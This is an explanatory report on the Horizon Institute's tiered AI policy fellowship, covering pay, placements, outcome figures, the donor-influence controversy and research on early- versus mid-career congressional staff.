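# Horizon's Junior Fellowship and the choice between early- and mid-career entry into US AI policy

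## What the Horizon Fellowship offers at each career stage

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that trains people with knowledge of AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, helps them find a policy post in the city and pays them while they hold it. It does most of this through the Horizon Fellowship, which takes people at three levels: junior fellow, fellow and senior fellow. The "junior fellowship" is the entry level of this program, with the same training and the same process for finding a post. Junior fellows work at think tanks, so a recent graduate who hopes to spend the year in a congressional office or a federal agency needs another route.

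Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that started the program, offered junior fellows only think tank posts in its first call for applicants in 2021. Horizon's call for the 2027 cohort, which appears in full in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), still limits them to think tanks. People at the other two levels apply to one of three tracks: executive branch, Congress or think tank.

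### What the three kinds of host do

A fellow works at a host organization, and the host, not Horizon, directs the work. The work depends a good deal on the kind of host.

Congress writes federal laws and controls federal spending. A member's personal office has a small staff, so one person may cover AI alongside several unrelated subjects, drafting bills and preparing the member for hearings and votes. Committee staff study their subjects in more depth, plan hearings, and question agencies and companies. On committees that handle legislation, they also negotiate the text of bills before a vote. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party have hosted Horizon fellows.

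Federal agencies carry out laws and decide much of what those laws mean in practice. The Department of Commerce runs export controls on AI chips, the State Department negotiates with other governments, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, decides which research to fund. All three have hosted fellows. The work can be very hands-on. One member of the first cohort helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' program of free COVID home tests and masks, according to an interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

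Think tanks have no formal power. Their staff study a question, publish on it, brief officials and congressional aides, and bring experts together. Junior fellows support this work. Open Philanthropy described the job in 2021 as research assistance plus operational work, such as organizing expert workshops and taking notes at them, with some chance to write short pieces for popular outlets. This apprenticeship is a better fit for someone who wants to learn how policy research works than for someone who wants to be close to where decisions are made.

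The hosts also differ in whom they can take. In a 2021 Q&A, Open Philanthropy said that executive branch offices are generally hesitant about non-citizens, who have difficulty getting a security clearance. Congressional offices may legally take permanent residents, though some prefer citizens. Think tanks are the easiest match for a non-citizen with the right to work in the US. They tend to care about degrees, which is the main reason the junior level asked for one. Open Philanthropy was willing to check with hosts about a strong applicant without a degree.

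### How the program began

The fellowship grew out of a hiring problem at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, joined CSET's launch team after a doctorate in political science and a brief period as a contractor at OpenAI. In 2019 Zwetsloot was helping to recruit CSET's staff. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and hiring them felt risky. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was often easier to take policy people and teach them the basics of AI. There were few programs where CSET could send the technical people it turned away.

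A fellowship takes much of that risk off the employer, since an outside body pays the salary and the employer has a trial year to judge the fellow. Zwetsloot had in mind people who could not get in because they were inexperienced in policy, so the program was meant from the start for 40-year-old engineers as well as 23-year-old graduates.

Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate the project because Zwetsloot had no nonprofit to run it through. It recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the award to January 2022. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts and the costs of running the program. According to Open Philanthropy's published list of placements, ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

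The original aims were narrower than Horizon's are now. The 2021 call was for applicants sympathetic to Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities, meaning its concern for how present choices affect the far future. Horizon has been a separate nonprofit since 2022, the year Charity Navigator gives for its tax ruling. Zwetsloot says Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money meant to buy particular policy outcomes, though critics still object to its donors' influence.

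Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, planned to be one of several funders of Horizon. The donor base has since widened, but it is hard to tell by how much. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. The largest, $11.8 million in 2023, came from Good Ventures, the foundation through which much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking flows. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave $75,000. Other grants came through the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). These three manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which individuals direct their own giving, so it is hard to tell who chose to fund Horizon.

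Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation written for philanthropists, bases its case on the scarcity of AI expertise in government. It reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, and attributes this to slow hiring and low pay.

### The three levels in 2027

Horizon counts people with under three years of full-time work as early-career, those with three to 12 years as mid-career, and those with more than 12 as senior. It calls these ranges typical, so they are not hard cutoffs.

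| Level | Typical experience | Tracks open | First term | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work and no PhD | Think tank | 6 months, renewable | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant full-time work, or a PhD | Executive branch, Congress, think tank | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow (new for 2027) | 12 or more years of full-time work, with extensive leadership experience | Executive branch, Congress, think tank | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 or more |

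The standard level, in the middle row, is less senior and less technical than people are likely to assume. Someone who has just finished a PhD and never held a full-time job can qualify. So can a lawyer or historian with three years of relevant work, and Horizon says it has already brought people from both professions into public service. Applicants do need to know something about the technology they want to work on, but they can show this through coursework, policy writing or serious self-study. Open Philanthropy was more direct about the low technical bar in the first call for applicants. It told them that people in Washington use the phrase "technology expertise" more loosely than people in San Francisco do, and that a few years in health technology could count as relevant to AI. One member of Open Philanthropy's first class had been a program officer at the National Academies of Sciences,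 Engineering, and Medicine and was studying part-time for a doctorate in health security.

The bar is even lower for junior fellows. In 2021, a few relevant classes or a term paper could be enough, and the 2027 call is open to current students.

Before Horizon had a senior level, its first call invited people in their 30s and 40s with more than ten years of experience, who would have joined as ordinary fellows. The senior level adds a salary that such people might accept and an expectation that hosts will give them work that matches their experience, such as leading a workstream or advising senior decision-makers.

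Renewal also works differently at each level. A fellow who renews may spend one year at a think tank and the other in Congress or an agency, in either order, as Zwetsloot explained in 2023. In 2021 a junior fellow's second term was another six months. Junior fellows are eligible only for think tanks, so renewing presumably does not get them into government.

### Pay and the cost of a year

In 2023 Horizon paid junior fellows $70,000 and fellows $105,000. For the 2026 cohort, Opportunity Desk lists $75,000 and $113,000, plus $15,000 towards health care. For 2027, junior pay rises by 4% and fellow pay by 15%. This widens the gap between the two levels to $52,000, from $35,000 in 2023 and $38,000 for the 2026 cohort.

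Zwetsloot's reason in 2023 for keeping salaries moderate was that Horizon wants people who will stay in public service, and paying too much would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. By that reasoning, the raise at the fellow level should bring in people who could not have afforded to take the job at $113,000, at a small risk that more fellows will leave when their funding ends.

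Each person also receives a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Adding those to the salary gives the direct cost of one full year:

- junior fellow: $78,000 + $23,000 = about $101,000
- fellow: $130,000 + $23,000 = about $153,000
- senior fellow: at least $190,000 + $23,000 = at least $213,000

Funding a junior fellow for three years therefore costs about as much as funding a fellow for two. But Horizon initially funds a junior fellow for only six months, which costs between $52,000 and $62,000, depending on whether Horizon halves the benefits and development stipends for a half-year term.

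These sums leave out the cost of training, selection and Horizon's own staff, which is not trivial. The 2022 funding was about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, when most of them probably earned not much more than $100,000. This comparison is rough because some of the money went to hosts and some may have paid for second terms. Still, $101,000 is probably too little for a donor to budget for a junior year. Much of the overhead is likely to be similar at every level, because everyone goes through the same training and placement process. If so, the gap in total cost between a junior fellow and a fellow is proportionally smaller than the gap in salary.

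### Two programs on either side of the fellowship

Horizon runs two other programs for people who are a poor fit for its regular fellowship. One of them, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, recruited in July 2026 and places experienced people in executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Unlike the regular fellowship, which helps people move into public service, it is for people who can contribute from the first day, including former government staff. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) lists it as a full-time, one-year fellowship.

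The Rapid Response Fellowship pays much more than the regular fellowship. According to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), the fellow track offers $170,000 to $200,000 or more, typically to people with two to six or more years of relevant experience. The senior track starts at $250,000, and Horizon looks for ten to 15 or more years of experience. These bands don't match the regular fellowship's levels. A security engineer two years into a career could in principle earn $170,000 in a federal office through this program, but would typically enter the regular fellowship as a junior fellow, on $78,000 at a think tank. The difference between the two posts depends more on how soon the person can be useful to an agency than on age. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who hold or have held a security clearance.

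The Career Accelerator is a nine-month remote program that people can fit around a job or a degree, and it does not place them in policy roles. Participants get a mentor, optional training of up to five hours a week in the first weeks, help with applications, and introductions to hiring managers. Horizon will also consider funding requests of up to $100,000 per person for things like unpaid or badly paid policy roles, courses, or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The program has no minimum education or work experience and is open to everyone from undergraduates to senior professionals changing fields. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Horizon Career Accelerator 2025* invited applications for the opening cohort by May 2025, and the current round runs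 from September 2026 to May 2027.

The Accelerator is especially relevant to early-career readers who want to work in Congress. Horizon hopes applicants will include students who want help finding a congressional internship, and the funding can cover living costs if the internship pays little or nothing. Horizon supports these students with advice and grants, but they still have to win the internship themselves.

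The senior level and the Rapid Response Fellowship, both new in 2026, extend Horizon's reach towards senior people. Horizon also kept the junior level, raised its pay slightly, and recruited another Accelerator cohort that is open to students, so the additions are not evidence of a judgment against junior entrants. The Rapid Response Fellowship addresses a shortage of specialist staff in executive branch offices, where junior fellows could not have gone anyway. Horizon added the new posts where it saw unmet demand. The money that supports one senior fellow for a year would support two junior fellows. Which option changes more depends on what each fellow does at the host and who would have done that work otherwise.

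## Applying, being placed and reading the outcome figures

Horizon closed applications for the 2027 cohort on August 30, 2026, and planned to make most offers by the end of November. The previous deadline was August 28, 2025, according to Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a repost of Horizon's call for the 2026 cohort. The next round will probably close in late August 2027. The process takes most of a year, and Horizon pays no salary until the fellow starts work at a host.

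### The 2027 cycle

Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. In the call that Binghamton University reposted, Horizon told applicants that it cares more about attitude, ability and knowledge than about formal credentials. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that Horizon also looks for humility and a willingness to work for a government salary in the long run. A strong machine learning engineer with no interest in public service would probably do badly.

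Horizon does not require policy experience and warns that good candidates often rule themselves out, which is an easy mistake to avoid. The odds of being selected are hard to estimate because neither the 2026 nor the 2027 call gives the number of applicants.

A more serious mistake is to pick a track where few hosts can take you. Rutgers lists the basic rules for 2027. Fellows must be eligible to work in the US, live in the Washington area during the placement and be able to start full-time by August 2027. Students who graduate by that summer can apply. A non-citizen with a work permit can meet these rules and still struggle on the executive branch track, because agencies are wary of people who will have difficulty getting a security clearance. In the 2026 cycle, Horizon introduced fellows to hosts within their own track, so a poor choice of track in August could leave someone with few possible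 hosts the following April. Anyone on a temporary permit should check that it lasts to the end of the term.

Junior fellows avoid this problem at first because they all go to think tanks, but they face it later if they hope to move to an agency.

Training takes about ten weeks, from January to March, and is part-time and online so people can keep their job or finish their degree. It covers how the federal government works, policy analysis and memo writing. It ends with a weekend in Washington where fellows meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. Horizon intends this partly as preparation for finding a host. Someone who quit a job in January to concentrate on the training would go without pay for several months.

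Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The hosts make the final decision, so fellows go through a second round of selection, this time by people with a particular job to fill. Horizon says most fellows get more than one offer. A six-month term leaves little time to recover from a bad match, so a junior fellow with several offers would do well to ask each host whether fellows can publish under their own names and whether it has ever hired a junior fellow after the fellowship.

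Most placements start in the summer. A junior fellow who starts in July finishes the first term in January, so they need to arrange a renewal or look for another job by the fall.

### Where junior fellows have gone

The best-known former junior fellow is probably Thomas Woodside, who worked at CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Zwetsloot had the idea for the program. Before that, Woodside earned a computer science degree at Yale, worked as an engineer at startups and NASA, and did research on machine learning safety at UC Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety. CSET's staff page, *Thomas Woodside*, lists several explainers on language models. In a February 2024 article, Woodside argued that Congress should write into law a White House order's requirement that companies building the most advanced AI systems report safety tests to the government.

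According to The Intelligence Horizon's podcast episode *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*, Woodside later co-founded the Secure AI Project and became a lead advocate for SB 53, a California law meant to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI models. This is a lot of influence for someone who recently held an entry-level post. But Woodside had worked on AI safety before joining Horizon's program, so it is hard to know how much of this to credit to the fellowship.

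Matthew Burtell worked on the same CSET team, which supports technical AI research through grants. He had been a network administrator on a US Navy aircraft carrier before studying computer science and mathematics at Yale, graduating in 2023 (CSET, *Matthew Burtell*). At CSET he helped evaluate grants, co-authored a report on military AI and wrote a Lawfare article with Helen Toner on how the government buys AI. He then joined TechCongress, a separate fellowship that places technologists in Congress (TechCongress, *Matt Burtell*). He worked as an AI fellow for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and is now a senior policy analyst at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank (AFPI, *Matthew Burtell*).

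Adrian Thinnyun's path is more ordinary. He has a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech and spent a year as a junior fellow at CSET, running its Emerging Technology Observatory platform. MIT's *Adrian Thinnyun* describes his next job as data research analyst at CSET, supporting the same project, and CSET's *Our Team* lists him in that role. For a donor, this is a fairly good result, because CSET hired him after having a year to judge him.

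All three seem to have had more responsibility than the support role that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, originally described. Woodside and Burtell published policy arguments under their own names within a year or so of arriving.

These cases are a poor guide to how junior fellows do on average. They all come from one host, which names former junior fellows on its website. Someone who left policy after six months would have little reason to mention Horizon on a new employer's page, so they would be much harder to find.

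### From a think tank into government

Burtell reached the Senate through a second fellowship. His CSET year gave him publications and policy experience for his application, but he had to compete again. A think tank fellow can also get there by applying for a job in the ordinary way, or through an offer from someone they met through the think tank's work.

Fellows at the standard level can move between a think tank and government more easily, because they can switch while Horizon is still paying them. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* reports that O'Neil, for example, would start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to an executive branch post. He had worked at several biotech startups before his master's degree, and Georgetown calls him a fellow, not a junior fellow.

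A junior fellow probably cannot do the same, since Horizon's 2027 call makes no exception to the think tank rule for a second term. Horizon might promote a junior fellow who has gained enough experience, but anyone counting on this should ask before accepting. Someone with two and a half years of relevant work who wants to be in government may do better to wait a year, or to apply at the standard level now, since the three-year threshold is typical rather than strict.

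### What the outcome figures measure

Horizon's outcome figures look very good and have changed slightly over time. The January 2026 figures come from MisuJob's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a copy of a Horizon job advertisement.

| Date | Where the figures appear | Fellows who found a host | What alumni did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, after 50+ placements | Founders Pledge | 100% | 100% stayed in policy and public service roles |
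| July 2025 | Rise | 100% | Over 90% in full-time policy and government roles; 100% in full-time policy and public service or graduate programs |
| January 2026 | MisuJob | 100% | "A large majority" stayed in policy and public service |
| July 2026 | Binghamton University | Nearly 100% | Over 90% in full-time policy and government roles |

The program has grown from 15 fellows in 2022 to 35 in the 2026 cohort, its largest so far. In a January 2026 advertisement, Horizon said that more than 80 fellows had received placements since 2022, and also that the fellowship had helped more than 100 experts fill policy roles. The higher number probably includes the 35 people who were then in training.

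Matching seems to have gone slightly less well in 2026. Horizon still gave the placement rate as 100% in January, but in July, after the 2026 cohort's matching period, it gave the rate as "nearly 100%". If one person out of about 115 had failed to find a host, the rate would be 99%, and with three it would be 97%. In either case, someone who gets into the program is very likely to get a placement.

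The placement rate is a less clear measure of demand for fellows, because Horizon pays their salaries and a host gets a trained full-time worker for very little money. The alumni figures are a better test, because they show whether employers hire fellows once they have to pay for them.

Horizon's July 2025 call included both the 100% and the 90% figures, so the difference between them is not a drop over time. The 100% figure counts alumni who went to graduate school, and the 90% figure apparently leaves them out. With 50 alumni, for example, "more than 90%" would mean at least 46 were in policy and government jobs, and the other four could all have been students. The 2027 call includes only the lower figure, perhaps because someone has since left for industry or because Horizon wanted a simpler claim.

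Even the stricter figure covers many kinds of jobs. Woodside's advocacy, Burtell's think tank job and Thinnyun's data work would presumably all count as policy roles, though none is in government. The figure also isn't tied to a set time after the fellowship, so it could describe someone's first job afterward or the one they hold three years later. A donor who wants to put more technical people into federal service should ask Horizon for the share of alumni in government two years after the fellowship.

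The larger problem is that nobody knows what these people would have done without Horizon. Horizon selects applicants who want a career in public service, so most of them would stay in policy even if the program did nothing except pay them for a year. O'Neil, for example, was already taking a master's degree to move towards policy. A useful comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed out in the final round. If 80% of them were also working in policy two years later, the program's effect on entry would be small, although it might still have got fellows better jobs or got them into policy sooner. Neither Horizon's calls nor Founders Pledge's assessment includes such a comparison.

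Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, as well as other people in US policy. All the fellows said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. This is weak evidence of a real effect, because the sample was small and people tend to speak well of a program that pays them or has recently launched their career. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The interviews are better evidence that Horizon finds strong placements, because hosts and fellows can observe those directly.

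None of these sources breaks the results down by level, which makes them much less useful for judging the junior fellowship. If junior fellows were a fifth of all alumni and everyone else stayed in policy, the overall rate would be above 90% even if only slightly more than half of the junior fellows had stayed. The real share of junior fellows who stayed may well be much higher. But junior fellows have no PhD and are the most likely to go back to school, so it would be a mistake to assume that the overall rate applies to them.

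### The dispute over donors

The main political objection to Horizon is that donors with an interest in AI policy are paying the people who work on it. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Bordelon raised the concern that this network was pushing fears of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda, at the expense of other problems and potentially to the benefit of AI companies tied to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the story for Fortune, called the influence covert. That word is too strong for the funding itself, since Open Philanthropy has published a list of the first cohort's placements.

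Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Many people in the effective altruism movement support these controls. One fellow had worked in support of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give US buyers of top chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

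Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the arrangement is a conflict of interest because the AI industry is placing its own staff in Congress, where they could write the laws that govern it. "Industry" is a loose description of Horizon's donors. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but export controls restrict what a company like Nvidia can sell. Stretton's point can still hold, since a foundation with strong views about AI also has an interest in the result.

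Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors hold a range of views, and that hosts direct all the fellows' work. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine that retold Politico's story.

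This is a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows instructions, and neither Politico's opening findings nor the Examiner's examples include a case of this happening. It is a weaker answer to the worry about who gets chosen, because a senator picks a fellow from a group that Horizon has already selected. In its call for the first round, Open Philanthropy asked for people sympathetic to its priorities, which is hard to reconcile with Levine's denial. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. It could also influence fellows through training, which in the 2026 cycle included sessions on AI and biosecurity policy debates. Zwetsloot says Horizon does not pass on policy positions, and outsiders could check this if Horizon published the reading list and speakers.

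The objection has less force for junior fellows, who do not draft laws or make decisions for an agency. Their work is often public and signed, so readers can take the funding into account. CSET, for instance, identified Woodside as a Horizon junior fellow when describing the article on reporting requirements. But Horizon's main defense, that it leaves the work to the host, is also weaker here. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder and CSET's main funder, so the same donor could still influence the work. A junior fellow who cares about independence should check who funds both the think tank and Horizon.

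### Which offices the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers

The Examiner says that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or the administration. This is right about the administration but probably wrong about most congressional fellows. The Act lets an outside employer lend someone to a "federal agency". The definition in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not list members' offices or committees.

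The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with the Congressional Budget Office. Fellows in such offices therefore almost certainly need another legal basis.

eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) sets out the rules for agency placements. The agency must certify that the nonprofit qualifies, which it does only if one of the nonprofit's main functions is providing services such as research, advice or education to governments or to universities concerned with public management. The nonprofit, the agency and the employee then sign a written agreement. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more, but it ends automatically if the person stops working for the nonprofit.

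The employee must also have held a career position with the lending organization for at least 90 days. This could be awkward for a program that starts paying people only when their placement begins. A fellow might meet the requirement by first spending a few months at a think tank, as O'Neil did, if the same organization employs the fellow throughout.

The rules set no minimum age, degree or length of work experience. A recent graduate who met the 90-day requirement could in principle be placed at an agency under the Act, so Horizon appears to have chosen to restrict junior fellows to think tanks.

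## Junior and experienced entrants in Congress

Horizon does not place junior fellows in Congress, but young people do much of the work there. The average House staffer was 32 in December 2024, according to *Congress By the Numbers* (2024) from LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff. LegiStorm estimated some ages by assuming that people finish college at 22, so the real average may be a little higher.

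### Who does what

A House member can employ up to 18 full-time staff on a fixed budget. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) describes the usual career ladder. Legislative correspondents, at the bottom, mostly answer constituents' letters and sometimes help with research. Above them are legislative assistants, who work on policy and draft bills, and a legislative director. A chief of staff runs the whole office. Only about a quarter of these staff do legislative work, so a full office might have four or five people to cover every subject that comes before Congress.

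Members' own aides matter most while a bill is being drafted. Committee staff then take over, and their jobs tend to be narrower. TechCongress, the fellowship that took Burtell to the Senate, described the new jobs of five former fellows in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Dhruv Kathuria became a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covering labor, trade, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technologies. Rahul Hebbar joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on technology export controls, technical standards and internet freedom. An AI specialist would probably use more of their expertise in Hebbar's job.

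Staffers affect what Congress produces. Kao and Ji studied about 2,800 staffers who moved between House offices from 2016 to 2022, comparing how many bills each office wrote before and after the moves. They estimate that staff account for at least 40% of the gap between offices that write many bills and offices that write few.

### Why newcomers get responsibility quickly

Staff turnover in Congress is high. The average staffer in Kao and Ji's data stayed in Congress for just over two years and held each job title for 1.3 years. According to the older *Congressional Capacity Brief*, most staff in charge of a policy portfolio had only one or two years of experience on Capitol Hill. LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* reports that turnover in 2025 was nearly 75% higher in Republican House offices than in Democratic ones.

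When someone leaves a team of four or five, the remaining staff have to take over the work. One TechCongress fellow's closest colleague left after two months, and the fellow covered the job until the office found a replacement. There are also few layers of staff between a new aide and the member. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, compared Congress to 535 small businesses in an interview in *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (Bannan 2021).

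Kao and Ji found that staffers affect an office's output as soon as they join. The estimate comes from staffers who had already learned the job in another House office, so it does not show that people new to Congress are useful immediately.

### What an engineer can do that a graduate can't, and the reverse

An experienced technologist has the biggest advantage in meetings with companies and lobbyists. Suppose a cloud company says it cannot tell what customers do with the AI chips they rent. Someone who has run that kind of system will have a good idea of what records the company keeps. A graduate who has only trained models for coursework would probably have to ask someone else.

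Experience also affects whether colleagues listen. In the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, Miesen and Manley (2020) asked people in and around Congress how much experience scientists and engineers should have before working there. There was no consensus, but most thought junior people would be less valuable because others would see them as less capable and credible. Part of this concern is about how people react to youth rather than what young people can do, but an aide whose colleagues don't listen will have little influence even if the advice is good.

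A graduate's main advantage is that they can take an ordinary entry-level job, starting by answering mail and learning how the office works. House pay starts at $45,000, and Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026) describes how hard it is to support children or parents on that salary. A 38-year-old engineer with a mortgage may only be able to enter through a fellowship or at a fairly senior grade.

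One congressional supervisor complained that fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose program recruits scientists with PhDs, struggled to work outside their research specialty. A graduate without a specialty may adapt faster to generalist work, though that is a guess based on one supervisor's remark.

Entry-level staff jobs in the House are becoming scarcer. According to *When Interns Become Infrastructure* (Awan, 2026), the number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and similar aides in House offices fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Offices increasingly rely on interns instead, and had more than 5,750 in 2025. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or come back to it, so an internship is a much less secure way in than a staff job.

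### TechCongress's early- and mid-career programs

TechCongress is the closest comparison for Horizon's levels, because it ran an early-career and a mid-career program side by side. In 2021 the early-career program, the Congressional Innovation Scholars, was for people who had about two to five years of experience, were in graduate school, or had just finished it. The mid-career program was for people with at least six years of experience. Both groups got the same training and worked in similar offices. Early-career fellows were then working for Senators Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul and for the Senate Commerce Committee. The mid-career program lasted three months longer and paid more.

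Moore told Bannan that the early-career fellows' impact was "just as great". He ran the program and, at the time of the interview, was recruiting for the early-career level, with a deadline less than four weeks away. He gave examples of fellows' achievements, such as drafting the first bipartisan bill on facial recognition, but did not say which level those fellows came from.

Moore's early-career group is also older than it sounds. Someone with four years of experience was early-career at TechCongress but would be an ordinary fellow at Horizon, which already places such people in Congress. So even if Moore is right, this is better evidence for hiring a 27-year-old engineer over a 37-year-old than for hiring someone straight out of college.

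TechCongress has since changed its levels. For January 2026 it offered a Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship, at $96,750 a year, to people with eight or more years of work or postgraduate study. It still called this its mid-career program in *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Someone with a six-year PhD and two years of work could therefore qualify as senior at TechCongress, while Horizon typically expects 12 years of full-time work for its senior level. TechCongress also pays well below either of Horizon's upper levels.

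In December 2025 TechCongress still described its fellows as early- and mid-career, so it is an obvious alternative for people who can't enter Congress through Horizon's junior level. Applicants to the senior level had to be US citizens or eligible for DACA, the program for some immigrants who arrived as children.

TechCongress's three focus areas for 2027 are climate and energy, government innovation, and science and research. AI is not one of them, but Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026) invited anyone with hands-on technology experience to apply by June 25. In 2021, Moore put applications at 200 to 300 per cycle. TechCongress placed 15 people in January 2026, so if interest has stayed about the same, about one in 13 to one in 20 applicants gets a place.

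By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows (about 27%) had become full-time congressional staff. TechCongress does not split this figure by career stage, so it doesn't show whether younger or older fellows are more likely to stay.

### The 2018 evaluation

Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) gives the most detailed account of what these fellows do. He interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. The Ford Foundation paid for the work (FedScoop, *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*).

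Seven of the ten fellows had used letters from members to agencies or companies, six had helped prepare hearings, and five mentioned meetings in the office. Only two had worked on bills. Letters are relatively easy to learn and can get a quick response. Writing a bill and getting it passed takes more skill and often more time than a one-year fellowship allows, so a technologist who goes to Congress for a year hoping to write a national AI law will probably be disappointed.

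Fellows could take on substantial responsibility within about two months. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another was ready to take meetings alone after a couple of months, but admitted that at first he probably created more work for his colleagues than he saved them. Much of what fellows learned early on was what is practical in a congressional office. One supervisor said that fellows often lack a "political filter", meaning a sense of whether an issue will get attention or matter to voters at home.

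Two of the fellows disagreed about what made them useful. One, who had more policy experience than most, credited success to being "an activist more than a technologist", and thought strategy and breaking problems into manageable pieces mattered more than deep technical knowledge. The other was wary of "overconfidence in a domain area I actually don't have expertise in". He had disagreed with two other fellows on an issue he knew well, and became more careful about issues he didn't. An AI engineer whose office also assigns them telecommunications and health privacy could easily be overconfident in the same way as those two fellows.

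Shorr did not compare career stages or set out to judge performance. In his interview questions, he called the fellows mid-career specialists, and Moore later described this program as the mid-career one. The finding about the first two months therefore mostly concerns people who already had careers. A graduate might learn just as fast, since much of what fellows had to learn was specific to Congress, but these interviews can't confirm that.

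### Experience in Congress and passing laws

Research on staff experience appears to strongly favor senior people. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) uses records of all personal staff in the House from 1994 to 2013 to compare the experience of each member's legislative aides with the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score. The score is based on how many bills the member introduced, how far they got and how important they were. The average score in each two-year Congress is 1.

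One of the study's two measures of experience was the total number of years that a member's legislative aides had spent in Congress. By this measure, the average member got no clear benefit from more staff experience. First-term members' scores, however, were about 11% higher for every five extra years of combined staff experience, with a margin of error from just above zero to 21%.

The results are stronger for the longest-serving legislative aide in each office. Each additional year this aide had spent in Congress was associated with an increase of about 0.034 in the member's score. For an average member, five more years corresponded to a score about 17% higher, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 29%. The increase was 14% for members who did not chair a committee and 36% for those who did.

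Most of these estimates compare the same member at different times, so they can't be explained by some members being better at passing laws and also keeping better staff. They could still reflect a member deciding to focus on legislation one year and hiring an experienced staffer for that reason. The first-term result is even weaker because it relies on comparing different members.

Crosson and colleagues counted only years in Congress, which limits how well their findings apply to career planning. An engineer with 15 years at a chip company would start with zero, the same as a 22-year-old. A 26-year-old who started as a legislative correspondent after college might have four.

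The score also leaves out much of what fellows do. It doesn't count letters or hearings, or measure the quality of a bill. If an engineer stops a member from introducing an AI bill with an unworkable definition of "model", the member's score could go down.

It helps to separate three things that people tend to lump together as experience:

- **Technical experience** is knowing how a technology works and what is hard about building it. Some graduates have a good deal of this, especially those who have done research.
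- **Professional experience** comes from managing projects, negotiating and dealing with difficult people, in any field. Mid-career entrants usually have more of it.
- **Institutional experience** is knowing how Congress works and whom to call. People get it mainly by working there.

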